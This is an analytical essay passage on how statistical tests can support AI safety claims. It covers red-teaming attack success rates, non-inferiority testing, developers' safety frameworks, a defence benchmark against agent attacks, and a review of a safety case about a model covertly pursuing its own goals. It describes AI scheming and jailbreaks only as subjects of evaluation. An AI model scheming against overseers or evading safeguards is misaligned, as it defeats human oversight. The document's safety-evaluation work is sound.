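The advice on new chemicals applies better to attackers. *The unsteady state and inertia of chemical regulation* recommends testing a substance in a range of plausible worst cases and showing that every attempt to prove it unsafe fails. This resembles red teaming, but attackers can invent new worst cases for an AI system after it is approved, while a chemical's properties stay the same.

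Non-inferiority trials, which compare a new drug with an existing one, are a precedent for claims about relative safety. Their null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse by at least a stated margin. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* observes that AI developers often argue similarly that a system is "no worse than baseline", even though nobody has formally certified the baseline.

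This kind of comparison requires many attempts. If two systems both have an attack success rate of 0.5%, showing that the new one is less than half a percentage point worse takes about 2,460 attempts on each system for 80% power, by the usual normal approximation. Testing directly whether the new system is below 1% takes 1,941 attempts in total. Small losses can also add up across versions. If each new version is a quarter of a point worse than the last, every version is less than half a point worse than its predecessor, but the tenth successor of a system at 0.5% has a rate of 3%.

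Senn (1993) identifies a deeper problem with trials that aim to show two drugs are equivalent. If such a trial finds a difference, that proves it could detect one, but if it finds none, as intended, there is no proof that it was competent. A red team with no successes lacks the same proof, which is why positive controls matter. Senn adds that a new drug could be highly toxic in combination with another treatment that the trial excluded. For an AI system, the equivalent would be an attack that works only with a tool or language missing from the test, and attackers would look for it deliberately.

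*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) applies both nulls to self-driving cars, with an acceptable rate of one severe outcome in ten million tests. The test of the unsafe null gives P = 0.37 with no severe outcomes, and the test of the safe null gives P = 0.18 with two. Neither result is decisive. The value of 0.37 implies about ten million tests, and at that size 0.18 is the probability of exactly two severe outcomes. The correct p-value, for two or more, is 0.26. Rejecting the unsafe null would take about 30 million tests without a severe outcome. Drivers in ordinary traffic are not trying to make the car crash, so a representative sample of driving can support such a claim for longer than a sample of attacks can.

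### What rules and developers' frameworks require

In Europe and California, the law relies partly on documents that developers write themselves. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU AI Office a safety framework that meets stated risk-management criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.

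Stelling and colleagues scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted mainly from established risk management. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. No developer scored above 10% for measurable safeguard thresholds. Stelling and colleagues' example of what was missing is a requirement that the jailbreak success rate be below 1%. Without such a threshold, neither null hypothesis has a p₀.

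The frameworks do describe unacceptable outcomes, but they leave out what a statistical test would need:

| Developer | What the framework says | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Realistic attackers are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" dangerous information | A number for "highly unlikely" and "consistently" |
| OpenAI | Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | The acceptable probability of such harm |
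| xAI | The limit for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage | The acceptable probability of such harm |
| Meta | Safeguards should reduce risk to "moderate levels" | A definition of "moderate" |

Anthropic's wording resembles the unsafe null because it requires a positive finding that attackers will fail. But it gives no number, so two evaluators could interpret the same result differently.

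A test also needs a consequence for failing it. Under the unsafe null, a developer that can't show its safeguards work should not release the system, yet Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks lack a clear, binding commitment to stop development in that case. OpenAI and Anthropic also had "marginal risk" clauses, which allowed them to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. Under its clause, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had already released similar capabilities without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk "would be small". Such a clause lets standards fall step by step, as a series of non-inferiority tests does.

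The review covers written commitments as of 2025, not what developers did, and later versions may differ. SaferAI staff wrote the review, and SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks, that of the technology company G42. The finding about thresholds is easy to check, though, because it depends only on whether the documents give a number.

Researchers who do run formal tests sometimes choose a null that doesn't address the safety claim. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), which presents a method for protecting AI agents, tests the hypothesis that "the defense changes nothing" by running the same 1,050 attack tasks with and without the defence. The defence blocked 385 attacks that succeeded without it, while 11 attacks succeeded only with it, giving a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁷⁸.

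This is overwhelming evidence that the defence helps, but it doesn't support a claim of "below 1%", because the 11 new successes alone are 1.05% of the tasks. In two of the individual comparisons, the improvement was not statistically significant because the undefended model already resisted nearly every attack. A system can therefore fail a test for improvement because it was already hard to attack.

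### Critics of thresholds and safety cases

The unsafe null gives little protection if the developer also chooses the threshold, since the developer with report A could claim "below 2%" instead. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to the public. In traditional safety engineering, society first decides how much risk to tolerate, and a safety case must then show that the system stays within that limit. Khlaaf and West criticise Google DeepMind's framework for using a safety case to set its targets.

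Khlaaf and West take nuclear power as their model. The engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, with a design target of 0.1. He thought technical experts should measure risks but leave decisions about them to democratic institutions. Engineers also rate safety functions by how often they fail when needed. A failure rate between 0.1% and 1% falls in the second-lowest of four levels, and the highest requires a rate below 0.01%. An attack success rate just below 1% would match only the second-lowest level. Even that comparison is generous, because these ratings don't assume that an intelligent opponent is trying to cause the failure.

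Khlaaf and West write mainly about military AI and attribute the companies' behaviour to an arms race with China. Their point about thresholds doesn't depend on that explanation, because any company that profits from release has a conflict of interest when it sets the standard.

Vague definitions cause similar problems in a published safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Google DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the argument. It had said elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe, but the reviewers thought the developer has to state what its claim covers until society decides. They used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion.

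The reviewers also questioned the safety case's assumption that the model could cause severe harm only if it were as good at acting covertly as the most skilled humans. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without any covert skill. Even if a test showed with 99% confidence that the model lacked this skill, as the safety case claims, the model might still be able to cause severe harm, whichever null the test used.

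*Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects to relying so heavily on tests at the end of development. It argues that existing safety cases for advanced AI present a system as safe because the developer can't find anything wrong with it. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and testing is only one part of the argument for their safety. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely confirms a decision already made.

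The unsafe null addresses part of this objection, because a developer can't pass just by finding nothing wrong in a small test. But it can't replace evidence about how the developer built the system. For attacks nobody has thought of yet, that evidence may be more useful than another thousand test attempts, since a design that limits what a successful attacker can do also limits the harm from those attacks.
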